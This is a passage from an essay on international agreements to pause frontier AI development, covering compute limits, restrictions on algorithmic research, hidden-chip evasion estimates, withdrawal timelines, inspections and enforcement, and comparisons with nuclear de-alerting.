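A limit on computation would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the limit could have matched DeepSeek-R1 by about spring 2026. After a little over four years, a run too small to need monitoring could do what now takes the largest permitted run. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, and governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower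 programmes.

A halt to AI development slows the technology that sets the deadline, which no nuclear measure quite does. De-alerting slows the use of a weapon that already exists, but the enemy's missile still arrives in half an hour. The closest nuclear equivalent is keeping submarines far from an enemy's coast, which lengthens their missiles' flight by only minutes. An AI agreement could in principle add decades, because the feared system does not exist yet.

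A pause would have to cover almost everyone. According to Scher and colleagues, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The obvious danger is a secret project. If an H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the sixteen chips that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities would need about four years to finish one training run at the limit. A thousand hidden chips, worth about $31 million, could finish it in a little over three weeks. The same thousand chips would need more than six years for a run a hundred times larger, which is nearer the scale of the leading companies' models. A government could therefore break the rules cheaply, but it would need far more hidden chips to gain a large lead, unless its researchers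 had secretly found much better methods.

A country could also leave the agreement openly. If its existing chips were running, it might need only months to reach a dangerous level, and fear of this could tempt others to restart first, much like the race to re-alert missiles. Suppose it would have a usable advantage six months after leaving. If the other countries still needed five months to respond, they would have one month of slack, as in the fast case without an agreement. If inspectors noticed within two weeks, and a response agreed in advance cut the time for judging to another two weeks, the slack would be four months.

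Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, since Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They rely instead on inspections and enforcement, which would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the violator's project. Such disruption resembles MAIM, although a government would be enforcing a shared rule and would have much better evidence of a violation.

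Enforcement of this kind conflicts with Mazarr's plan to hide and disperse AI infrastructure so that nobody can destroy it, because the MIRI agreement requires other countries to know where the chips are. Inspectors could help a saboteur, which is a serious weakness if countries keep racing. Under a halt, that risk could discourage cheating, because a country that restarted its chips would know that its rivals could find them.

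Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND volume, questions whether slower progress would be safer. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments do not know how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is strongest against a slowdown without inspections, which would prolong the uncertainty, and much weaker against one where each government can see what the other is doing.

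Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wants to halt AI development, and that the United States would lose its lead if it did halt. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and other measures to build confidence. The dialogue and alert channel of 2026 would fit that early stage, but in November Bessent was still saying that American laboratories had to stay ahead.
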